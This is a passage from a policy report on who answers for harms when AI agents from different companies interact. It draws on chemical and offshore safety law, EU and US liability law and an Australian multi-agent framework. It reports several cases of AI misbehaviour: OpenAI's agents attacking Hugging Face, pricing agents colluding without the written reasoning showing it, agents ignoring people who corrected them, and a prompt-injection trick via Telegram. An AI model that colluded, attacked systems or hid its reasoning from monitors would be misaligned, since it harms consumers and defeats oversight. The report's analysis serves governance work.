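| Notice of who is in the group | The authority |
| Accident prevention policy and safety management system | All three operators, each for its own site |
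| Safety report and internal emergency plan | The depot and the store, each for its own site |
| External emergency plan | The local authority, using information from the operators |

No document argues that the three sites are safe together. Each safety report covers one site and treats the neighbours as part of its surroundings. The external plan covers a wider area, but it is about how the emergency services respond after an accident. The paint factory writes no safety report, although a fire there could reach the depot.

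The depot and the store are still in a better position than the two developers in the bedding negotiation, because the same authority receives both safety reports. If the depot assumes a smaller fire next door than the store describes, an inspector can notice. But the domino rule does not require the inspector to compare the reports.

The operators must also cooperate to warn neighbouring sites not covered by the regulations, such as an office block. Nobody had a similar duty to warn the care home that was waiting for its bedding.

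### What an exchange of information would have missed at Buncefield

At the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, several companies ran neighbouring sites. On the night of 10 December 2005, one of them, Hertfordshire Oil Storage, was filling a tank with petrol from a pipeline. The tank's gauge stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow failed. Petrol spilled over the top and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded early the next morning. The fire burned for five days and engulfed more than 20 tanks. The accident injured 43 people but killed nobody, partly because it was a Sunday and nearby offices were almost empty.

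An earlier form of the domino duty was already in force at the time of the explosion. But operators and regulators had expected the worst accident at such a depot to be a burning pool of fuel, and they had not thought so powerful an explosion was possible in the open air. Exchanging full safety reports would not have helped neighbouring sites, because their reports would have contained the same mistake. Feakins and colleagues ask who decides which hazards a safety case must cover, and that question applies just as much to a group of sites as to one.

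Investigators also found a weakness in the connection between two companies. Three pipelines supplied Hertfordshire Oil Storage, and its control room had little say over how fast or when fuel arrived through two of them, which another company operated. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into the tank rose from about 550 to about 890 cubic metres an hour. The domino duty is mainly about policies, reports and emergency plans, which change over months or years, and the control room needed to know what was coming down the pipe that night. (Better information might not have prevented the accident, since the main cause was the tank's faulty equipment.)

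AI agents are more like the pipeline than the storage tanks in this respect. A deployer that knows how the other side's agent behaved in last year's tests may still need to know what that agent is doing now.

### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept pumping

The offshore rules grew out of the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform run by Occidental Petroleum. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers started a pump that was out of service for maintenance. Leaking gas exploded, and connected platforms made the fire worse. The disaster killed 167 people.

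Pipelines connected Piper to two other producing platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Both kept pumping oil after the first explosion. Pressure in the shared pipeline pushed some of this oil back into Piper's broken pipework, where it fed the fire. The heat then burst the gas pipelines, starting with the one from Tartan.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the managers of Claymore and Tartan were badly prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. Texaco ran Tartan, but Occidental ran both Piper and Claymore, so sharing an operator did not solve the problem. OpenAI similarly failed to notice what its own agents were doing together. Stopping the oil sooner would not have put out the fire, because the gas pipelines already held a great deal of gas at high pressure.

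Cullen recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, and Parliament made this a legal requirement in 1992. HSE now advises in a code of practice, *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations*, that an installation's emergency plan should reflect an agreement with pipeline owners and other installations on when and how to shut a pipeline. A manager in the position of Tartan's would then already know what to do when a fire started.

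### The joint safety case that Britain gave up

In a combined operation, one installation does work for another, and the work could materially affect the risk to people on either installation or to the environment. For example, a mobile rig might drill a new well beside a production platform. The platform's "duty holder" is its operator, and the rig's duty holder is its owner.

From 1992, the two companies had to write a joint safety case before starting, which is the nearest thing in either industry to a safety case with several owners. A schedule to the 1992 regulations, *Particulars to be Included in a Safety Case for Combined Operations*, required them to demonstrate that they would coordinate their management systems to reduce the risk of a major accident as far as was reasonably practicable, and that the work would not push any equipment past its design limits.

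According to Mondaq's *New safety case regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*, new regulations in 2005 replaced it with a simpler notification and required each installation's own safety case to include a general description of how the duty holder managed combined operations. The present rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, keep this arrangement. The notification must summarise the hazards the companies found and describe how they will coordinate, but it no longer has to demonstrate that equipment will stay within its design limits.

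### How a rig and a platform get permission to work together

1. Each duty holder's own safety case already explains how it would coordinate with others in a combined operation, how they would review the dangers together and what effect the work could have on the installations.
2. For the particular job, the duty holders carry out that joint review. They also authorise a "bridging document", which sets out how their two management systems will fit together.
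3. One of them, the lead duty holder, submits the notification at least 21 days before work starts. It gives the dates, any equipment that the existing safety cases leave out, the hazards and the measures to control them.
4. The other duty holder agrees or refuses online. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Competent Authority Portal (‘CAP’) Industry User Guidance Combined Operations* (2018) explains that the regulator receives the notification only after everyone has agreed to it.
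5. Inspectors look at the notification and can ask questions. If the duty holders hear nothing more from the regulator, they can start on the planned date.

The lead duty holder files the notification but does not take over the other's responsibility. Each must keep its own installation out of the operation until someone has sent the notification, and must make sure that the work then follows the agreed plan. Breaking these rules is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

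The regulator can stop the combined operation from starting by objecting to the notification. If it considers the proposed safety measures insufficient, the regulations forbid both duty holders to operate their installations at all until the regulator is satisfied, even if the weakness is in only one company's part of the plan.

However, the burden of proof differs from that of an ordinary safety case. An installation cannot operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case, whereas a combined operation can begin unless the regulator objects. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* lets inspectors skip an inspection if they record why. To object, they need evidence as strong as for a prohibition notice, the legal order that stops dangerous work. The duty holders must argue fully that each installation is safe, but for the combination they mostly have to describe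 what they will do, and the regulator has to find any fault.

A committee of two companies can't make decisions quickly enough in an emergency. HSE's code calls for one person, normally the installation's manager, to have overall charge on an installation, with clear authority to act. In a combined operation, the duty holders must arrange beforehand how they would coordinate escape, evacuation and rescue between the installations. They should also have enough trained people on each one, and nobody should have conflicting emergency jobs. The companies have to settle how the two managers' authority fits together, and the regulator has at least three weeks to ask about it.

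### Knowing who the neighbours are

Both schemes depend on the companies knowing whom they are dealing with. A fuel depot stays in one place, and the rig's owner knows months ahead which platform it will work beside. A hospital's AI purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier it has never dealt with and finish in four minutes. No regulator could review that pair beforehand, and a 21-day wait would remove the reason for using an agent.

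A regulator could still name groups of agents using criteria other than distance. One group might be firms whose security agents can block one another's traffic. Another might be traders whose agents run on the same model, as in the example of 100 firms that all sell at once. Chemical sites qualify partly because of the dangerous substances they hold, and the equivalent for agents might be their permissions, such as how much money they can spend or which systems they can shut down.

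To do this, the regulator would need a register. Operators of chemical sites must tell the authority what they store, and deployers would similarly have to report which model an agent uses and what it can do. Registration would be a heavy burden for someone using an agent to buy a washing machine, but a reasonable one for a bank or a power company.

The regulator would find it harder to decide which firms belong in the group than it would on an industrial estate. Heat and blast weaken with distance, so a plant 50 kilometres away is usually irrelevant, but an AI agent can deal with a firm on another continent as easily as with one across the road. If the regulator included too many firms, each would receive information about thousands of others and probably read none of it.

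### Equipment that changes every month

Offshore duty holders must thoroughly review a safety case at least every five years. For most material changes, they send the revised case to the regulator three months ahead, or six weeks ahead if the change relates to a combined operation. If two AI developers each updated an agent once a month, on evenly spaced dates, one of the agents would change every 15 days. If every update required a new 21-day notice, the agents could never interact.

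The offshore rules avoid some of this problem by distinguishing between kinds of change. If the companies want to use a different rig, they need a new notification. If they make a material change to the plan, they must tell the regulator as soon as practicable, but the 21-day period does not start again.

Agents could follow a similar rule if the parties agreed on which changes were material. The limit suggested for the bedding negotiation was holding firm 10% of the time. An update that raised the rate from 4% to 7% would need a test but no notice to the other side, while one that raised it to 12% would need notice before release. The rule would work only for behaviour that somebody had thought to measure, so it could miss a new version that held firm as often as the old one but started lying about delivery dates.

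The developer would also have to take part. Two signatures are enough for a rig and a platform because a rig's owner controls the rig. But deployers often do not control the models inside their agents, so a notification signed only by the hospital and its supplier could be out of date within a day if the developer changed a model.

### A neighbour that can use what it learns

Sharing a depot's safety report with the plant next door does not change how petrol burns. The depot may want to keep some details from thieves or competitors, but the neighbour cannot use the report to profit from a fire. In the bedding negotiation, by contrast, each side could profit from what it learned about the other's agent.

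For pricing agents, exchanging information directly could even break the law. If two petrol stations told each other how their software would respond to a price cut, they would be sharing much of what a cartel needs. A regulator could avoid this by acting as the authority does in the domino scheme, where it also passes on the information each operator needs. It could collect test results from both stations and tell each only whether its assumptions about the other are roughly right. Even that answer would reveal something, especially if a firm could ask again with slightly different assumptions.

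Offshore, requiring both duty holders to agree is a safeguard, because each has workers who could die if the plan is bad. With pricing agents, agreement between the firms is the danger, and the drivers who pay more do not sign the document. The same is true of the care home. A notification for agents would therefore need someone to represent outsiders, or at least a section on who else could lose.

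People can also abuse emergency rules when they gain from triggering them. The manager of an oil platform does not have to worry that someone will start a fire on a neighbouring platform to make him close a valve. But if two firms' security agents had to stop and wait for a person after three rounds of blocking, an attacker who knew the rule could provoke three rounds to switch off the defences.

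### One report for each site or one document for each pair

If a market with 20 agents were treated as a domino group, each operator would write one report that took account of the others, making 20 reports. If each pair of agents needed its own bridging document, there would be 190. The domino scheme is therefore much easier to extend to a large market, but under it nobody argues that the combination is safe. The joint review offshore directly addresses how two installations affect each other, and it is practical because few installations take part in any one operation.

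The offshore method suits agents that deal with each other regularly and could do serious harm. The hospital and its usual supplier of gloves could write a bridging document of a few pages. It would name both agents and their current models, give the dates of the contract and state the main hazard, a shortage of gloves if the talks stall. The hospital could lead, since it knows its stock and a failure would harm its patients. If the agents still had not agreed on a price three days before the gloves were due to run out, the supplier would ship a box at last month's price, and people would settle any difference in price later.

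Even this simple rule needs checking for bad incentives. If last month's price was £11.50 and the market has since fallen to £10, the supplier's agent earns more by stalling until the rule takes effect. The hospital could remove most of that gain by using a published market price instead. A rig's crew has no such reason to wait for the evacuation plan to start, so engineers who review a bridging document rarely have to ask whether anyone would profit from an emergency.

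## European and American law on who answers for an AI agent

When one AI agent hands part of a job to another, the companies behind the two agents may not learn of each other until a customer sues. The owners of a drilling rig and a platform, by contrast, know at least three weeks beforehand that they will be working together.

Suppose a pharmacy in Lyon asks an AI agent from company X to have €40,000 worth of insulin stored overnight and delivered. X's agent finds a transport agent run by company Y and tells it to "store at 5 degrees". Y's agent passes this instruction to a warehouse agent run by company Z, an American firm, and Z's agent sets its cold store to 5 degrees Fahrenheit, which is −15°C. Freezing ruins the insulin, which thaws before it reaches the pharmacy. A patient injects some of it and ends up in hospital.

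Each agent worked as its developer intended. X had tested its agent with European suppliers, who all use Celsius. Y's agent forwards storage instructions unchanged to avoid introducing mistakes. Z states in its documentation that temperatures are in Fahrenheit. Nobody at the pharmacy or the three companies chose this combination of agents.

### What the AI Act requires beforehand

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is its provider, and whoever uses the system in their work is a deployer. In the insulin case, X, Y and Z are each the provider of their own agent, and the laboratory that trained the language model inside X's agent has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The pharmacy is a deployer of X's agent. It is less clear whether X or the pharmacy also became a deployer of Z's agent, which neither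 chose.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or systems intended for listed uses, such as education and the administration of justice. Arranging deliveries is not a listed use. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. X's all-purpose assistant might therefore have to meet the rules for high-risk systems while Y's transport agent and Z's warehouse agent did not, even though all three contributed to the mistake.

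Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use and make it as resilient as possible to errors, including errors that arise from interaction with other systems. The resilience duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring an argument about interaction harm. To meet it, X might have to show that its agent always states the unit when it passes on a number. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, have someone oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The pharmacy's logs would show what it asked X's agent to do, but not what Y's agent told Z's agent.

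None of these high-risk duties apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's regularly updated briefing, *AI Act* (2025), gives the current dates.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
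| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the Act's list |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the high-risk duties will work well for agents even then. They see the problem of many hands here too, since no company has a full view of the risk. The Act accounts for several companies contributing to a system, but it relies on those further down the chain to manage risks using what the developer tells them. For example, X could pass on everything the laboratory had disclosed about its model and still know nothing about Z's thermometer settings.

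Some companies have no role under the Act. If Z had offered ordinary software instead of an AI agent, it would have been a tool provider. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act mostly leaves tools to contracts between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but X has no contract with Z. Providers must also report a serious incident once they can establish that their system caused it, but each of these companies could truthfully say that its own agent had not malfunctioned.

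Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that companies already have to submit, for instance in the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. If many agents were mixing up units, the pooled information could reveal the pattern. Pooling it there would also add work for the office, which had about 125 staff in late 2025, most of whom do other things.

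### Other AI systems in the Code of Practice

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) call the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interactions between agents. Both work for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

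An appendix to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists possible sources of systemic risk. The tendencies it says a model may have include "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" and "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems". Its contextual factors include "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems".

A company that signs the Code therefore has to consider these interactions when it looks for risks, but only as possible causes. The Code names only four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Any other risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The insulin case does not meet the first condition, because much older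 software could also have confused Fahrenheit with Celsius. Price collusion is more likely to qualify, because language models can learn it without special training and the Code gives economic security as an example of what may be at risk. To assess that risk properly, a laboratory would have to test its model in markets with its competitors' models.

The Code does not require a developer to show that another developer's model is safe. A signatory may do less work on a new model that is similar to an existing safe one, but only if it has enough information about the existing model. A signatory is presumed to have that information about its own models, but a competitor would have to share nearly everything about its model, including the parameters.

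The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires each signatory to decide who within the company owns each risk, who oversees its management, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The Code has no equivalent requirement for risks that two companies create together.

The experts who led the drafting expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*. X, Y and Z would probably not be among them.

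### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also concentrates on the largest developers. A company that trains frontier models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law's definition of a catastrophic risk has two parts:

- The model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
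- It would do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion, but later amendments aligned the law with California's. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed a federal bill with a similar threshold.

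Most of the interaction harms discussed so far fall outside this definition.

| Interaction harm | Why California's definition excludes it |
|---|---|
| The frozen insulin | One person is injured, the damage is €40,000, and no agent does anything on the list |
| The care home without bedding | A failed negotiation is not on the list and damages no property |
| Pricing agents that keep prices high | Price-fixing is not on the list, and the losses come from many separate sales |
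| Security agents that block each other's traffic | This might count as a cyberattack, but the damage would have to exceed $1 billion |
| A stock market crash like that of May 2010 | A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage |

The single-incident condition excludes some very large losses. If shoppers with a weak agent overpaid by $2.45 per purchase, as in Anthropic's staff market, their losses would reach $1 billion after about 408 million purchases, but no single incident would have caused them. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software unless the model materially contributed to the harm. When three agents cause harm together, each developer may argue that the other two agents contributed more.

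High thresholds make sense for laws meant to prevent disasters, and requiring developers to publish a framework for every small loss would be excessive. But company frameworks, such as OpenAI's, now use much the same thresholds, so the laws give developers no reason to consider smaller harms. Gardhouse and colleagues add that both laws leave out small developers, whose agents may be just as capable. The laws also do not compensate victims. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the money goes to the state.

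### Who can claim in Europe

The patient and the pharmacy would have to seek compensation under different laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the damage even if the manufacturer was careful. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

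The patient could use it, but she would have to prove that one of the agents was defective and that the defect caused her injury. In judging whether an agent is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it, including those that connect to it. An agent that accepts European orders and reads a bare "5" as Fahrenheit could well be defective on this test, even though it worked as documented. The court can order the companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely. If both X and Z are liable, she can collect the full amount from either.

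The pharmacy could not use the directive if it is a company, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for work, and it excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help a shopper whose agent overpaid. The AI Act gives private parties no right to sue. The pharmacy would therefore have to rely on its contract with X or on national law, under which it would usually have to show that somebody was at fault.

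In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims of this kind. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Europe therefore has a fairly strong law for people injured by AI products, but no EU-wide law for businesses that lose money.

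### "The other company's AI did it"

If the pharmacy were in Fresno, X's agent might have asked for 41 degrees, meaning Fahrenheit, and Z's agent might have read this as Celsius and left the cooling off. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

On the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Anita Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses this defence when several companies' agents interact. The law's wording seems to cover all of them. A bigger difficulty is that each company can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault. For example, X cannot argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that Z's agent misread the number.

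Courts have older rules for harm involving several parties, and Srinivasan explains why they are hard to apply when agents choose one another while a job is already under way. In product law, a company that supplies a sound component is usually not liable for a defect in the finished product, but the company that assembles it is. A carmaker chooses its brakes, tests them in the car and can refuse a bad batch, whereas X, if it counts as the assembler, never saw the parts of its product. The European directive makes a manufacturer responsible for a component that someone else connected to its product only if the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. X may have consented to whatever its agent selects by building an agent that selects other agents, but courts have not settled this.

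Employer-type liability is harder to apply when agents pass tasks to other agents. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, and Britain's consumer regulator applies the same idea to a shop's sales agent. This works when the shop deployed the agent itself. But when X's agent hands a task to Y's, the arrangement looks more like hiring an independent contractor, and a business is usually not liable for a contractor's mistakes unless it chose the contractor carelessly. If Z's agent then becomes involved, it has no authority from either the pharmacy or X.

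Joint liability exists for cases where several parties' wrongs combine to cause one harm, so it may seem the best fit. The pharmacy would first have to show that each company did something wrong and that this contributed to the loss. That requires knowing what the agents told one another, and Srinivasan notes that most systems do not record this.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), in *Harvard Magazine*, describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers that approaches the problem through ownership. They compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law. A low-risk system with an answerable owner is like a pet dog, and a dangerous system that nobody controls is like a wolf. The classification is useful for single systems, but in the insulin case the patient ends up in hospital even though all three agents are pet dogs with known owners.

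### One developer at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, critics easily decided which company should answer for it. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer. It had built the agents, set their task, decided what they could access and kept the records. The European Commission could question the company directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what they have changed since.

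It was harder to establish that OpenAI had broken a law, because the main American law against hacking requires intent and no person had intended the attack. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, yet nobody would be liable under present law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning is strongest for criminal law. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, and the case would then depend on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to contain its tests.

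If the agents had come from three companies, each company would have held only part of the records. Because the agents had encouraged one another, each company could have argued that its own agent would have stopped without the others. An investigator would have needed all three companies' help to check these claims.

### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. In October, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the policy to cause disputes over who pays.

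Two proposals in Congress would change the law. One, the AI Agent Accountability Act from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the most detailed account of its terms. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. The act might cover two firms' security agents that attack each other, but not the frozen insulin, a failed negotiation or high prices.

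The CLAIM Act, a draft from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is broader. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help the patient, who has no contract with X, Y or Z, but she would probably still have to show which developer's agent had caused her injury.

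A third draft could weaken the state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed requiring large developers to address catastrophic risks under federal law and barring states, for three years, from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. This might suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act. AB 316 would be more likely to stay in force because it concerns what a defendant may argue in court.

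None of these proposals has become law, and any that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the next Congress may be more receptive.

### Logs, shared debts and a presumption

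Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Draft standards for identifying agents and keeping such logs already exist. In the insulin case, the log would show within minutes that the number 5 had passed through three systems without a unit, but not who should have added it. Logs would also be of little use against pricing agents that never exchange messages.

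Srinivasan also wants explicit rules on who pays, and offers several options. Suppose a court finds X 20% at fault, Y 30% and Z 50%, and Z is bankrupt. If each company pays only its own share, the pharmacy recovers €20,000 of its €40,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full €40,000 from X, and X can then recover €12,000 from Y but nothing from Z. This would give X a strong reason to stop its agent from dealing with uninsured companies, though it seems harsh that X ends up paying €28,000 for a loss that was mostly other companies' fault. California mixes the two approaches. Defendants who share fault are generally jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering.

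Another option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. X would then know before any accident that it would probably have to answer for the whole chain, so it would be the natural party to take responsibility for a safety case. It could limit its agent to partners that state their units, or have the agent repeat each instruction back in full. Small firms might suffer, because X could protect itself most easily by dealing only with a few large companies.

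The presumption works only where there is a coordinator. Y's agent also delegated work, so X and Y could disagree about which of them was in charge. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating over bedding do not work for each other, and neither do competing pricing agents or two firms' security agents. Joint and several liability is more useful in those cases because it does not depend on anyone having been in charge, though it still requires each company to have done something wrong.

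### Whether liability alone would produce safety cases

Supporters of liability argue that lawmakers need not require safety cases. A company that has to pay for the harm its product causes will want to find hazards before they cause any, and it knows the product better than any regulator does. Its insurers and business partners may also demand a written safety argument. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, members of both parties argued that liability would give AI companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports.

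The argument is sound when one company causes the harm and victims can prove it. With several companies, the incentive can disappear. Suppose a confusion over units ruins one delivery in 1,000, at a cost of €40,000 each time. The expected loss is €40 per delivery, and a check that prevents it costs €2, so somebody should clearly add the check. A company gains from doing so only if

*p* × *s* × €40 > €2,

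where *p* is the chance that the victim can prove the case and *s* is the share of the loss that the company would have to pay. If proof were certain and the three companies split the loss equally, each would save about €13 per delivery by adding the check. But if victims can prove only one case in ten, each company saves €1.33, and nobody adds it. Making X pay the whole loss raises its saving to €4, which is enough. Better logs would also help, by raising *p*.

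Insolvency weakens the incentive further. If a start-up with €50,000 in assets deploys an agent that could do €5 million of damage, the start-up can lose at most 1% of that amount. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for drivers, but insurers need some record of past losses to set a price, and there is hardly any for agents that choose their own partners.

Some harm is also hard to foresee. Under negligence law, a company generally pays only for the kinds of harm it should have anticipated. Strict liability removes this limit and may encourage companies to search more widely for hazards. But the operators at Buncefield had a strong financial reason to prevent the explosion that destroyed their depot, and they did not think it was possible. Other losses never reach a court. Some victims do not know about their losses, such as shoppers whose agents bargain badly. In other cases no law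 forbids what happened, as with most pricing software that matches competitors' prices without an agreement.

Liability can discourage a company from writing a safety case. If X records that its agent might confuse units and then decides that a check is too expensive, the pharmacy's lawyers will use the document to show that X foresaw the loss. Where liability depends on fault, a careful safety case also helps protect X, which can offset this risk. Under a strict liability rule such as the CLAIM Act's, the document would benefit X only if it prevented accidents.

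## The Australian framework for agents that cross organisational boundaries

The pharmacy's insulin froze because X, Y and Z had no common rule for stating temperatures. Courts can divide the loss among them afterwards, but companies could also agree beforehand on how their agents will identify themselves, exchange instructions and settle disputes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* sets out in detail what such an agreement would need. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the framework for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026.

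### Three tiers

The framework sorts deployments into tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common, regardless of the agents' abilities. A company moves between tiers by deciding where to let its agents work.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Why one side might trust the other | Who can act on a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | It deployed both agents | That organisation |
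| Federated governance | Several organisations, each with its own agents, under agreed rules | The rules bind both sides | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared framework for what passes between them |
| Open environments | Each organisation governs its own agents, with no central authority | It can verify a claim, or it has no reason to | Each organisation for its own agents, and groups that build voluntary standards |

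Groups of agents can go wrong even when they have a single owner. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary with the same title, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. The rest treated the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and put all their effort into recovering it, even though people kept telling them there had never been a list. The owner of such a group can at least fix the problem, for example by using a mix of models or restoring an earlier state.

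Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both follow common rules. Walmart already does something close to the glove negotiation, using agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, although the suppliers still negotiate through people. In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, so much of the evidence behind the framework comes from simulations.

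A deal can also move between tiers. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling over bedding on a marketplace with rules for agents are under federated governance. But if the buyer's agent follows a link from the seller's agent to a private chat, the marketplace's rules no longer cover what they do there. The security company Zenity Labs showed that this can happen when it tricked an agent into accepting messages from an attacker's bot on the messaging service Telegram.

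### What one member of a group cannot see

Suppose several hospitals and suppliers let their agents trade gloves under common rules. Each organisation can inspect its own agent but may be unable to reconstruct how a mistake happened. If a hospital's agent orders 1,000 boxes through a broker's agent and 10,000 arrive, the hospital, the broker and the supplier each have a log of their own agent's actions. Unless the logs identify agents and orders in the same way, investigators may not be able to match the entries and find out where the quantity changed.

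A member also cannot see what the whole group is doing. Reid and colleagues give the example of shopping agents that all switch to whichever insurer or energy company has the lowest price. One company cuts its price slightly, gains many customers, and then raises its price. The agents then leave for the next-cheapest company, which does the same. Each agent has followed its instructions, so examining any one of them will not reveal a fault.

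A member also can't test all the agents together, because it has no access to the other members' agents. It can build stand-ins and test against those, but the results are only as good as its guesses about how the real agents behave. In the bedding negotiation, both developers wrongly guessed that counterparties would hold firm 10% of the time.

### What the members would have to share

The framework proposes an agreement that binds the organisations, along with remedies in the technical systems through which their agents interact. Most of the technical remedies depend on a shared way to identify agents. Each agent would carry a credential that links it to an organisation, and any counterparty could check it. Each organisation would then sign the record of its own agents' actions with a cryptographic key, and investigators could join these records into one log. Reid and colleagues acknowledge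 that a signature does not prove that the action happened. But signing makes it hard for an organisation to change its account later, and a false entry would probably contradict the other organisation's record.

The agreement would also define the terms that agents use. A common message format alone would not have saved the insulin, because agents could still interpret a 5 in the temperature field differently. The members would have to agree that the field means degrees Celsius. They would also name an arbitrator for any remaining disputes and decide beforehand which evidence counts. Otherwise, each side may honestly argue that its agent acted properly on its own reading of the contract.

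Cancellation periods help when an agent signs something its owner did not want. Reid and colleagues describe a procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of negotiation, its owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it signs a contract above the new limit. A cancellation period would let the owner withdraw. However, the travel agency's agent reserved too many hotel rooms because cancelling was free, so the agreement would also need a cancellation fee or a limit on how often agents can cancel.

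Every member would have to take part in joint evaluation, in a shared test environment that resembles real conditions. Testers could look for stalled negotiations, price-fixing or malicious instructions that spread from one agent to the next. The methods are still crude. Testers have to simplify the environment because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and they have to repeat each run many times because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

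Firms that gain from collusion have no reason to look for it, so the agreement would have to require monitoring. In one of the framework's examples, a marketplace first looks for collusion in the pricing agents' written reasoning, then checks price patterns if that fails. Price patterns are probably better evidence, because in the test of a small DeepSeek model, the written reasoning gave almost no sign that the model had become strongly collusive.

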